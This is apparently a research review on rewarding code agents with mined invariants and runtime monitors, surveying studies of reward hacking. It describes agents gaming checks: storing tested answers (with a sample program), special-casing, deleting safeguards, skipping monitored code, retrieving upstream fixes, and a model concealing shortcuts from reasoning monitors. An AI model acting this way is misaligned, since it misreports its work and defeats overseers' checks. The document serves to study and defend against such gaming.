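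The rules could also miss patches that cheat in ways older repair tools did not. Suppose an agent adds a special case to `allocate` that returns `[34, 33, 33]` for the exact call in the bug report. On the four existing tests, the function's arguments and results are the same as with the reference patch, so Daikon would find the same invariants at its entry and exit. Mining the patched program again could reveal a difference only if the tests included new inputs.

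Checking every rollout this way would also be slow. Invalidator took about seven minutes to assess each patch, with a separate limit of five hours per patch for mining the invariants. At seven minutes each, the 9,600 rollouts in the experiment by Cui and colleagues would take about 1,100 hours to assess, excluding mining. Monitors avoid most of this work because they check existing invariants instead of mining new ones, but they would miss errors like the one in Math-84.

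The results on search are harder to apply to code agents. GenProg often could not build a correct patch, whatever score it used, while a language model can write new code. In *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (Farzandway and Ghassemi, 2025), a model that received the failing tests, the suspicious parts of the code and the results of its earlier attempts repaired 44.93% of 3,902 bugs. A more detailed score might therefore help a code agent in cases where it could not help GenProg.

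Training would also optimise against the score far more heavily than these searches did. Each search tried at most about a thousand patches for one bug and then started afresh. Reinforcement learning carries whatever earned a high reward into later tasks, so an agent could learn a general way to exploit a flaw in the score that a short search would rarely find. None of the repair studies tested whether a score based on invariants stays reliable under such optimisation.

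## Do step rewards drawn from execution help language models write code?

Nobody appears to have trained a language model to write code with mined invariants as the reward, or with handwritten assertions and contracts that a monitor checks while the agent's program runs. However, several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use other information from running or verifying code as a training signal. They moderately support the claim that a more detailed signal helps, but offer very little support for the claim that it is harder to game.

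### The closest attempts

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the reward comes from a program verifier, which proves that code meets its specification on every input. The verifier needs loop invariants and other annotations to complete a proof, and writing them is the main bottleneck in practice. Unlike mined invariants, these loop invariants have to be proved.

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), also close in subject, criticises earlier methods for expressing their intermediate signals mainly in ordinary language instead of as executable assertions. But it treats mining from executions as a separate, older approach. *SpecCoder* (2026) trains a model to analyse a specification before writing code, but still measures correctness by the share of tests passed.

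The other relevant experiments reward a model either for predicting what a program will do or for the code it writes. Only rewards for the code resemble the proposal to use mined invariants.

### Predicting the values of variables

In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed the model an input and one of its own programs that had failed tests, then asked it to predict the final value of each variable. The reward was the share of values it predicted correctly.

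Suppose the program is the faulty `allocate` and the input is the call from the bug report. The function's three variables end as 3 (the sum of the weights), 33 (the last share) and `[33, 33, 33]` (the result). A model that predicts 3, 33 and `[34, 33, 33]` receives 0.67 for getting two of the three right. A model that predicts all three correctly receives the full reward, although the program is wrong. The reward therefore depends on how accurately the model predicts the program's values, not on whether the program works.

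Jiang and colleagues mixed these questions with ordinary programming tasks that had an outcome reward. The baseline was GRPO, a common training method based on group comparisons, using only the outcome reward. The following table gives the percentage of short programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder solved at the first attempt:

| Training | HumanEval | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench | Average |
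|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 88.4 | 50.6 | 34.3 | 57.8 |
| GRPO with tests only | 87.2 | 60.0 | 35.4 | 60.9 |
| CodeRL+ | 90.9 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 63.7 |

CodeRL+ outperformed GRPO by an average of 2.8 percentage points. On HumanEval, the gain amounts to six of 164 problems. The model improved much more at predicting a program's output, from 66.0% with GRPO to 85.0% with CodeRL+.

Gains in code writing were larger in some other set-ups. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 30.9% to 42.1%, and with PPO, another training method, Qwen's average rose from 54.3% to 61.7%. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only predictions of inputs and outputs, results were worse on every type of task. This suggests that the values inside a program contain useful information that its final output lacks, which is also an assumption behind mined invariants.

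*DiDPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later found a less consistent benefit when it used CodeRL+ as a baseline for its own method, in a setting where models edit code over several turns. On five standard benchmarks, CodeRL+ averaged 42.7% with a 7B model, against 42.8% for GRPO, and 53.2% with a newer 4B model, against 50.6%. On three sets of competition problems, CodeRL+ scored higher than GRPO with both models, at 9.8% to 5.7% with the 7B model and 17.2% to 15.2% with the 4B model.

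The two papers' results are hard to compare directly. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model solved 69.3% of HumanEval in the later study and 88.4% in the original one. The later study also used the same training settings for every method, and these may not have suited CodeRL+.

### Rewarding correct intermediate states

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded predictions at several points in a program. A larger model first inserted print statements after important assignments, after loops and before each return. The model being trained then had to predict every printed value in order, followed by the program's output or, in some tasks, its input.

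Each correct prediction earned 1. A second term in the training signal favoured correct steps that led to more correct steps:

bonus for a correct step = 1 + share of later steps that are correct

If a model got the first, third and fourth of four values right, the first would earn 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67. An incorrect step earned no bonus.

The step rewards made the model's reasoning more accurate. On one set of output-prediction tasks, a model trained on final answers alone got 84.5% of the answers right but only 66.3% of the intermediate values. With step rewards, the figures were 91.6% and 80.7%. The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean reaching a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so these results show less reward hacking in that sense. They do not show whether a model would exploit weak tests when writing code.

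The effect on code writing was much smaller:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.4 | 83.5 | 18.2 | 63.4 |
| CodeReasoner 7B, trained on final answers | 87.6 | 82.4 | 17.8 | 62.6 |
| StepCodeReasoner 7B | 90.1 | 85.0 | 19.4 | 64.8 |

The gain over the original model is 1.4 percentage points on average, and about three problems on HumanEval. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, with the same model trained for the same time on ordinary programming tasks with tests.

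Even the gain in prediction depended partly on the print statements. When the researchers removed them from the test programs, StepCodeReasoner scored 84.8% on one benchmark and 77.0% on another, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0% and 77.7%. StepCodeReasoner may therefore have learned to follow marked steps more than to simulate code execution in general.

*ExecVerify* (2026) separates reasoning about execution from writing code more explicitly. In its first stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers questions about which lines run and how data moves through a program. The second stage trains the model to write code. The execution questions therefore prepare the model to write code but are not used to score the code it writes.

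### Rewarding the code itself

The most encouraging evidence for automatically generated checks comes from unit tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 14B model was trained with rewards from tests written by a 4B model. The improvements were comparable to those from training with correct, labelled tests, so checks don't have to be handwritten to provide a useful reward. But a unit test usually specifies the exact result for an input, while many mined invariants, such as "no share is negative", only restrict it.

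Other designs give partial credit for the behaviour of the finished code. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) describes a method for Verilog, a chip design language in which one module can have several output signals. The method feeds random inputs to the generated module and compares each output signal with that of a reference module. It then identifies the code that produces each signal, so training can favour the correct parts of a module that is wrong overall. Mined monitors could likewise link a violation to one function, but they would compare its values with inferred rules instead of a known correct result.

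*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives partial credit to agents that work on whole repositories. Each stated requirement has one or more hidden checks, and the agent earns credit for those it passes. Breaking a single protected behaviour reduces the reward to 0. Rewarding progress and penalising regressions in this way is close to the reward proposed for mined invariants, but the checks must be reliable enough to justify such a severe penalty.

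### Sharing out the credit for code changes

DiDPO keeps the ordinary outcome reward and estimates which code changes contributed to it. It collects the edits from all rollouts on a task, groups similar fragments, and compares the rewards of the rollouts that contain them. A fragment's local advantage is its rollout's reward minus its group's average, divided by a scaling factor.

Suppose three of four rollouts add nearly the same lines to `allocate` to count the spare cents, and only one of the three passes the tests. The average reward for these three is 0.33. Before scaling and any discount for time, the lines get a local advantage of 0.67 in the successful rollout and −0.33 in each of the other two. These values add up to 0, so code that appears in both good and bad attempts gets little net credit from the local term. The final advantage is the usual advantage for the whole rollout plus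 1.2 times this local term.

The method did clearly better than GRPO on the researchers' benchmarks:

| Model and benchmarks | GRPO | DiDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, five standard benchmarks | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, five standard benchmarks | 50.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, three competition sets | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, three competition sets | 15.2% | 22.1% |

In an ablation on APPS, a large set of programming problems, detailed credit helped only when combined with the outcome term. The full method solved 31.3% of the problems, compared with 23.8% without the local term, the same as GRPO, and 10.4% without the outcome term. Treating each edit as a single unit instead of splitting it into fragments lowered the rate to 25.0%.

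Performance fell when the weight of the local term exceeded 1.2. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model learning edits that resembled successful ones but did not work together as a program. A reward from mined invariants could fail similarly if an agent satisfied many local properties without solving the task.

DiDPO supports finer credit assignment more than it supports using program values, because it never records those values. It also cannot help when every rollout in a group fails, which is when monitors would add new information.

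There is some evidence that rewards computed without running the code can help on hard problems. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards for diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly refining a whole draft. Training was more stable with these rewards than with test execution. Static checks were more reliable on the harder problems, while similarity to a reference solution worked better on the easier ones. Diffusion models learn differently from the models behind most code agents, so this result may not carry over.

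### Scoring an agent's progress

A score for each step can also guide an agent without reinforcement learning. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) labeled over 15,000 recorded actions using simple signs of progress, such as opening a relevant file, changing the right file, running a command successfully, getting better test results and avoiding repetition. They then trained a model to predict the labels. When the agent had several possible next actions, it took the one with the highest predicted score.

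The comparison used 100 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 mini as the agent:

| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 57% | 51% |
| Average steps | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| Average cost per issue | $0.029 | $0.053 |

The agent needed fewer steps but resolved six fewer issues in 100. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows no sign of an improvement. The score was almost unrelated to success, averaging 0.489 on resolved issues and 0.482 on unresolved ones. An agent can open the right file, edit it and run the tests while still misunderstanding the bug.

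This is poor evidence against mined invariants, because most of the signs described the agent's activity instead of the program's values. It does show why a designer should check that a score separates good rollouts from bad ones before training on it. Dihan and Khan could have found the problem from recorded rollouts, without running the guided agent.

Training with a learned step score has also done worse than training with tests. CodePRM is a reward model trained on execution traces to judge intermediate reasoning steps. Jiang and colleagues found that training with it gave an average of 58.7% on code writing, below GRPO's 60.9%. *Beyond Binary* (2026) attributes two general weaknesses to learned reward models: misalignment with the real goal and the compute needed to run them.

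### What temporal contracts reveal about successful agents

A *temporal contract* is a rule about the order of events, such as "check the policy before issuing a refund". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns such rules into automata, similar to the one for the ledger, and uses them to check agents' tool calls. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet. Separating the two makes it possible to tell an agent's mistake from a failure elsewhere.

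One experiment applied 37 rules to 4,464 recorded conversations from a customer-service benchmark with three domains. A task counted as reliably solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. Claude 3.7 reliably solved 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When the attempts also had to be free of violations, it scored 0% in every domain.

Most of this drop came from a single policy rule, which forbids an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful conversations. Without this rule, the scores for success with full compliance were 59%, 26% and 19%. Other violations looked more serious. For example, in the telecom domain, o4-mini often acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

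The contracts therefore detected errors that did not show in the final outcome, which supports the claim that process checks provide more information than outcome checks. But a reward that required full compliance would have given Claude nothing on these tasks, mainly because of one habit. A single false invariant could also reduce such a reward to zero.

Xiao and colleagues leave training on the contracts to future work, but they used them to block forbidden actions in another benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly rose from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. Blocking a bad action is easier than teaching an agent to choose a good one, so this result is little evidence of how well the contracts would work as a reward.

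They also mined some contracts from recorded attacks, in which hidden text tried to make agents misuse their tools. Contracts based on the tasks' specifications reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the mined contracts reduced it to 1.7%. But they tested the mined contracts on the same attacks they had mined them from, so the 1.7% rate is weak evidence of how well those contracts would stop new attacks.

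### Why passing a verifier favours weak specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for writing specifications. The model received a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and had to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. In the simplest version, the model earned a reward if its output compiled and the verifier could prove that the program met the specification.

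This encourages weak specifications because a program that meets a strong postcondition also meets every weaker one, while adding a clause can make the proof fail. A very strict precondition also makes the proof easier, since the verifier has to consider only a few inputs.

When trained with the verification reward alone, the models learned to exploit it. As training continued, more specifications passed the verifier but their quality fell, because the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead.

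Yan and colleagues therefore added a *subset reward*, which compares the generated specification with a reference. The verifier has to prove two statements:

1. Every input that the reference precondition allows, the generated precondition also allows.
2. On those inputs, the generated postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

Suppose that the reference specification for `allocate` requires sensible inputs, one share per weight, the correct sum, and shares within one cent of their exact values. For the repaired function that gives spare cents to the shares on the left, the rewards would be:

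| Generated specification | Passes the verifier | Earns the subset reward |
|---|---|---|
| There is one share per weight | yes | no, the postcondition is too weak |
| `total` must be 0, and then every share is 0 | yes | no, the precondition is too strict |
| Same rules as the reference | yes | yes |
| Same rules, and spare cents go to the left | yes | yes |

The subset reward slightly lowered the share of specifications that passed the verifier but substantially improved their quality. On 300 harder programs that combined several functions, the final 14B model's output passed the verifier 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning and 2.7% for the Claude model that generated the data.

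The last row of the table shows a limitation for code agents. A stronger specification can just describe one implementation in more detail, as the rule about spare cents does. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, and a verifier checked them only against the code, so they could include the code's bugs. The trained model's task was to annotate existing code, so the experiment does not show that it learned to write better programs.

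*AuXSpec* (2026) instead trains a model to write better specifications. The model writes each postcondition from a problem description in two forms, one suited to proofs and one that a computer can run. A proof establishes that both forms agree on all valid inputs, so test cases can supply the training reward. The 27B model outperformed all frontier models tested on a benchmark of 300 expert-reviewed problems, and it outperformed the baselines on problems from another source. This suggests that reinforcement learning can improve specifications, which might provide better monitors for a later code agent.

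### Evidence about gaming

Re:Form gives the clearest example of gaming among these experiments, even though its verifier never accepts a false proof. A reliable checker isn't enough if the model can choose an easy property to check. Mined invariants would avoid this problem if the designer fixed the list before training, because the agent could not replace a strong property with a weak one. The list could still be too weak to begin with.

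*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model with a reward that gave credit for several stages of producing verified Dafny code. The validation reward peaked at 0.581 after 430 training steps, then fell to 0.539 by the final checkpoint, when the training reward was 0.752. Overfitting could explain this gap. The reward could also rise if a model changed the problem to be verified without triggering the checks against cheating, so a higher reward does not necessarily mean better programs.

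The main comparisons for CodeRL+, StepCodeReasoner and DiDPO measured accuracy on held-out problems. Accuracy can show whether training helped, but not how often the models earned the full reward for wrong code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) measured reward hacking during training, but by monitoring the agent's behaviour rather than the program's values.

Any trial of mined invariants would also have to run long enough for flaws in the reward to appear. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rewards based on its own confidence, which require no execution. With the best of these rewards, the model scored 16.6% on a coding benchmark after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps of test-based training. But training on confidence also pushed the model toward short answers, which earn high confidence scores. By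 step 100, the average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and with one of the rewards, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

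## How could an agent satisfy every monitor and still be wrong?

A program earns full reward from the monitors if it violates none of the checked properties on the checked inputs. It can still be wrong unless the properties fully specify correct behavior and the inputs are varied enough to expose every error. An agent can write a wrong program that passes by mistake or by exploiting the reward, and training reinforces it in either case.

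### The programs that pass

Suppose that four monitors check `allocate`. Three check valid properties: the shares add up to `total`, there is one share per weight, and no share is negative. The fourth checks the false invariant that the shares are in ascending order. On the call from the bug report, `allocate(100, [1, 1, 1])`, they sort programs as follows:

| | No monitor fails | A monitor fails |
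|---|---|---|
| Correct program | Gives the spare cent to the last share: `[33, 33, 34]` | Gives the spare cent to the first share: `[34, 33, 33]` |
| Wrong program | Gives everything to the last share: `[0, 0, 100]` | Rounds every share down: `[33, 33, 33]` |

On this call, 5,151 results satisfy the three valid properties, because there are that many ways to write 100 as an ordered sum of three non-negative whole numbers. Only three of these results are correct, meaning that each share is within one cent of its exact proportional amount. The false invariant cuts the 5,151 results to 884, which makes the checks look much stricter, but it also removes two of the three correct results. Adding the missing one-cent rule would leave only the three correct results.

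Checking more calls doesn't help here. A function that gives everything to the last share satisfies all four monitors on every sensible input. The final tests do reject it, because they expect `[50, 50]` for the first recorded call and the function returns `[0, 100]`. But an agent can get past both the tests and the monitors by storing the three tested answers:

```
answers = {
    (100, (1, 1)): [50, 50],
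    (90, (1, 2)): [30, 60],
    (60, (1, 2, 3)): [10, 20, 30],
}

def allocate(total, weights):
    key = (total, tuple(weights))
    if key in answers:
        return answers[key]
    return [0] * (len(weights) - 1) + [total]
```

This program passes the three tests and breaks no monitored property on any input. Adding the call from the bug report as a fourth test would not fix this, because the agent could add that answer to the table too. Even a monitor for the missing rule about proportions would detect no violation if it ran only on the tested calls, because the stored answers are correct.

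The table of answers looks deliberate, but the last line could also be a placeholder that an honest programmer forgot to replace. The low cheating rates of some recent models therefore reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

### What training does with the wrong programs

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when an automated check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer passes the check, and *q* the share of passing answers that are wrong. The reward depends only on *p*, while the probability of a correct answer is

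*p*(1 − *q*)

Suppose training raises *p* from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 10% to 40%. The average reward rises by 20 percentage points, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 54% to 48%.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on *q*. The first is how common wrong answers already are among the passing ones. The more common they are, the more they contribute to each update, which tends to make them more common still. The second is how learning carries over between answers. Changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones can also make the wrong answers that pass more or less likely. For example, learning to edit until the reported call gives the right result might increase special-casing even more than it increases real repairs.

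The initial share of wrong answers among those that pass therefore matters. In a small simulation, correctness kept improving when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined throughout when it was 50%. The few percent of wrong fixes in Rajan's audit are below all three rates. The simulation is far too simple to show that code agents are safe at those rates, but it suggests that monitors could help by rejecting some wrong patches early, even if they miss others.

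The researchers also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

The training log of such a run cannot reveal the problem. When the program with stored answers earns full marks, the log is exactly what it would be if the developers had wanted the last person to get everything outside the tested cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the log can distinguish such possibilities, even with access to every reward, probability and gradient. No such method can guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer. A reviewer can spot the error by knowing what `allocate` is for, which the log does not record.

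Even limited outside information helps a lot. When the researchers used the true verdict on every passing answer to penalize the wrong ones, 97.2% of answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they used verdicts on a random quarter of the passing answers. These verdicts were always right, whereas people and models who review patches make mistakes. The analysis also assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer, but false invariants do reject correct answers.

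### Missing properties

A designer can look for missing properties before training starts by generating wrong programs and seeing which earn full marks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies this idea to the checks used in reinforcement learning, running them on large numbers of generated answers to find defects, such as accepting printed text as evidence that a function works.

For `allocate`, the designer could start with the correct result `[34, 33, 33]` and alter it. Removing a cent breaks the rule about the sum. Moving 20 cents from the first share to the second gives `[14, 53, 33]`, which breaks none of the valid properties, so no property on the list checks proportions. Rajan altered the outputs of reference solutions to scientific tasks in this way and exposed weaknesses in the scoring that attacks by a language model had missed.

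The gap is easier to find than to close. A language model can write more checks, but in Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also failed on the reference patch. Running each new check on the reference patch filters these out, but a remaining check may still pass only patches that share the reference patch's design. The search also finds only the kinds of error that its generator produces, and a policy in training may produce others.

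### Stored answers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel to storing the tested answers. In its logic task, the model sees descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The list gives the right direction for every train in the task, so it passes a check that only compares directions, but it contains no rule.

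The researchers detected these lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again, because a list of names fails after the change while a real rule about red cars still works. Models in the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, which were trained with automatically checked rewards, produced such lists, and the models without this training never did. With GPT-5 mini, the number of lists rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as its reasoning effort increased. Across all models, 40 lists came from the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 from the ten harder ones. Hard tasks are also where a process reward would be most useful, so a designer can't assume that gaming will be rare there. Some of the lists looked like rules, which would make them harder to notice in review.

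Renaming also helped during training. Helff and colleagues trained one copy of a model with the ordinary check and another with the renamed check. The copy trained with the ordinary check relied increasingly on lists, while the gap between the two checks stayed near zero for the other copy. This is encouraging for using fresh inputs, although it comes from a single kind of logic puzzle.

Unlike a new test, the monitor on the sum doesn't need a known correct answer, so it can be used on any valid call. The designer could therefore generate new totals and weights for every check. But new inputs expose a wrong program only if they make it break a monitored property, and a program that gives everything to the last share breaks none of the valid properties.

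Comparing two calls is closer to what the researchers did with the trains. Doubling every weight leaves the proportions unchanged, so `allocate(100, [2, 2])` should return the same shares as `allocate(100, [1, 1])`. The program with stored answers returns `[0, 100]` for one and `[50, 50]` for the other. But an agent could get around this check too, by dividing the weights by their greatest common factor before looking up the answer:

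| Program | Three tests | Three valid properties | Same shares after doubling the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything to the last share | fail | held | held |
| Stores three answers | pass | held | violated |
| Stores three answers under simplified weights | pass | held | held |
| Correct repair | pass | held | held |

Swapping the weights would expose the third program, since it returns `[30, 60]` for weights `[1, 2]` and `[0, 90]` for weights `[2, 1]`. Each new comparison rules out some wrong programs and makes a general solution more attractive relative to a collection of special cases. The comparisons don't guarantee a general solution, and the fresh inputs must still be valid.

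### Code that never reaches a check

A monitor at the exit of `allocate` runs only when the function returns normally. An agent could make the function raise an error whenever a division leaves a spare cent, and make the caller catch the error and skip the payment. Every call that reaches the monitor would then satisfy it. The agent could instead write a second function for the real work and leave `allocate` in place for the tests to call.

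One remedy is a coverage requirement, which sets a minimum for how often execution must reach each monitor. The designer could require at least one call to `allocate` to return normally after a division that leaves a spare cent. A similar requirement would expose the Math-84 patch, which ended every calculation after one step.

The minimum number of calls to require is hard to choose. Suppose the reference patch calls `allocate` 200 times during the tests and the agent's version calls it 20 times. The agent may have bypassed the function, or it may have sensibly reused stored results. Requiring at least one call avoids penalising the sensible version, but an agent can satisfy that by calling `allocate` once and ignoring the result.

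Placing the monitor closer to the final output makes such tricks less useful. If the project prints invoices, a monitor on the printed amounts covers every function that could have calculated them. But a monitor placed there gives less information about which edit caused a violation, so the designer loses some of the detail that made a process reward attractive.

### Deleted functionality

Most of GenProg's passing patches amounted to deletions, and language models sometimes produce similar errors. One of the wrong fixes that Rajan found in the SWE-smith data, for a login service that issues access tokens, removed the checks that a request uses an encrypted connection and an acceptable signature method. Another, in the R2E-Gym data, set a browser cookie for every subdomain of a site even when the developer had switched that behaviour off.

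Mined invariants are poorly suited to detecting a missing safeguard. Suppose that every request in the tests uses an encrypted connection. A miner might then report that the connection is always encrypted. If the agent removed the check that rejects unencrypted requests, the monitor for this property would still pass, because the tests never send an unencrypted request and so don't show whether the service would reject one.

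The remedy is to send a request that the safeguard should reject and compare the patched program's response with the starting program's. If the starting program refuses and the patched one issues a token, the patch has probably removed something important. Nobody has to write down the rule in advance, but a person or a tool has to come up with the request.

The comparison can also raise false alarms, since some issues require the agent to remove a restriction. Running the same request with the reference patch applied helps settle these cases. If the reference version still rejects the request, removing the restriction was probably not part of the task. If it accepts the request, the comparison is not evidence against the agent's patch.

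### Code that fits false invariants

An agent can also raise its score by satisfying false invariants that correct code would break. In a single task the error is local, but over many tasks the policy could learn general habits, such as sorting results or avoiding small values.

A designer can look for false invariants during training by comparing rollouts that pass trusted tests with those that fail. If 30% of the passing rollouts break the rule about ascending order but only 5% of the failing ones do, the rule is probably false, or at least harmful as a reward. This check has to happen early, because once the policy has learned to sort its results, hardly any rollout will break the rule. Keeping a collection of correct patches from before training would avoid this problem, but the collection would cover only the solutions that the earlier model or the developers wrote.

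### Influence over the mined runs

The agent has the most influence over the properties when the designer mines them from the agent's own code or tests. The agent could remove an inconvenient rule by including a run that breaks it, or gain properties that are easy to satisfy by writing tests with very similar inputs.

Models that write both code and tests have shown a comparable problem. *Code-A1* (2026) describes how a single model that can see the candidate code learns to write trivial tests, because the reward for passing them offsets the penalty for testing badly. If the model sees only the task description, it can't tailor the tests to the code, but the tests become generic and miss errors specific to an implementation.

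If the invariants are mined from a fixed version of the program, using inputs the designer chose, the agent can't influence them. The drawback, as with the generic tests, is that the monitors contain no invariants for any new function the agent adds. They can check that function's effects only where it interacts with existing code.

*Code-A1* instead trains two separate models with opposing goals. One is rewarded for passing tests, and the other for writing valid tests that the code fails. A similar setup for invariants could reward a second model for proposing properties that hold on the reference patch but fail on the agent's. This would encourage the second model to look for real errors, but also to propose accidental features of the reference patch, such as "spare cents go to the left". Testing each proposal on several correct implementations would make proposing such features less rewarding.

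An agent can also tamper with any check that runs in an environment it can modify, so the designer should run the monitors and calculate the score in a separate environment.

### Withheld monitors

A designer can measure gaming by hiding some monitors from the reward. For example, the reward could use 80 of 100 valid properties and leave the other 20 for evaluation. If the score on the 80 rises from 0.85 to 0.98 while the score on the 20 stays at 0.85, the policy is probably learning to satisfy particular monitors instead of writing better code.

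It is less informative if both scores rise together, because the code may be improving overall or only in ways that both sets can detect. Splitting the list for `allocate` at random would not expose the function that gives everything to the last share, because the rule it breaks was never on the list. Withheld properties are more useful if they come from a different source, such as documentation or a different miner. Re:Form found the weak specifications by comparing them with reference specifications, which the reward for passing the verifier had not used.

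A withheld set also loses its value with use. If a designer trains ten policies and keeps the one with the best score on the 20 properties, those properties have influenced the result, though less than if they had been part of the reward. After many such choices, the designer needs new properties.

### Watching the agent as well as the program

Catching an agent that copies the developers' fix requires monitoring its actions. *The Verification Horizon*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in June 2026, reports an experiment on this kind of cheating. The team had already removed later commits from each project's history and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it, but the agent still retrieved parts of a solution in 4.3% of training rollouts. These rollouts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall.

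The team then added a monitor of the agent's behaviour during reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The system logs every command, network access and version-control operation, the files that the agent opened or edited, and the final patch.
2. The monitor compares the log with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix or opening a page that shows it.
3. If a pattern matches, the training method applies a penalty to the tokens (the small pieces of text that the model generates), so the shortcut earns less.
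4. After each stage of training, a language model reviews a sample of new rollouts, concentrating on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Recurring new shortcuts go onto the list for the next stage.

The following results are averages over three sets of GitHub issues. The paper calls a rollout clean if it passes the tests without triggering the monitor. The last row is the sum of the two above it:

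| Share of rollouts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, while the clean pass rate rose by 20.3. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Late in that model's training, the pass rate could keep rising while clean performance fell sharply.

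The real improvement is probably smaller than reported, because the same monitor shaped the training and defined what counted as clean. An agent that found a shortcut outside the list would raise the clean rate. Still, the total pass rate fell, as one would expect if the agent had given up some shortcuts. If it had only learned to disguise them, there would be no obvious reason for it to pass fewer tests.

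The team also built another safeguard, a language model judge that explores each task and decides whether the issue is clear and whether the tests match it. The paper's introduction attributes the results in the table to both the monitor and the judge, but the table compares training with and without the monitor. In a separate experiment on a different version of the model, training on tasks the judge approved improved results on two of the three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

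This experiment tested a method related to mined invariants. Its monitor checked the agent's actions but never a value inside the program, so the experiment cannot show how well monitors on program values would work.

### Why the checks have to change

The team concludes more broadly that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves. Any automatic check captures only part of what the user wants. A weak agent can't find ways to score well without doing what the user wants, so a higher score usually means better work. A stronger agent finds more of these ways, and training reinforces them. A check also stops being useful once every rollout satisfies it, and the designer then has to improve it before the policy can learn more.

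The training run partly supports this argument, since the reviewers kept a list of patterns that they could extend as new shortcuts appeared. But the paper does not report how a fixed list would have done, so the benefit of updating it is unclear. A sufficiently complete check might also stay effective much longer than the argument implies. A monitor that checked all four written rules of `allocate` on fresh and varied inputs would leave little to exploit in that function, however capable the agent became, but few functions in real projects have such short and complete specifications.

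Mined invariants are fairly easy to update because a tool can mine them again whenever the program or its tests change. But mining again with the same tests would mostly produce the same set of properties, with the same gaps. In the Qwen experiment, the updates came from reviewing what the agent had done. A comparable update for `allocate` would start with a high-scoring patch that a reviewer had found to be wrong, add an input that exposes the error, and mine the trusted version of the program again with that input included. If the miner couldn't express proportionality, the reviewer would still have to supply that property or a test for it.

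When the list of monitors changes, scores from before and after are no longer comparable, and a drop may mean only that the checks have become stricter. A designer who wants to track progress therefore needs a separate set of tests that stays the same.

### When a penalty hides the problem

A penalty can also teach a model to conceal what the designer is looking for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then wrote about shortcuts less often but did not take fewer. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

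*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. In a similar run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in cheating-related words. It was a small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

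The result applies most directly to a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, because a model can leave out the sentence "I will store the expected answers" and still write the same code. But to satisfy a monitor that checks the sum, `allocate` has to return shares that add up to `total`, so a penalty for breaking that rule changes the program itself.

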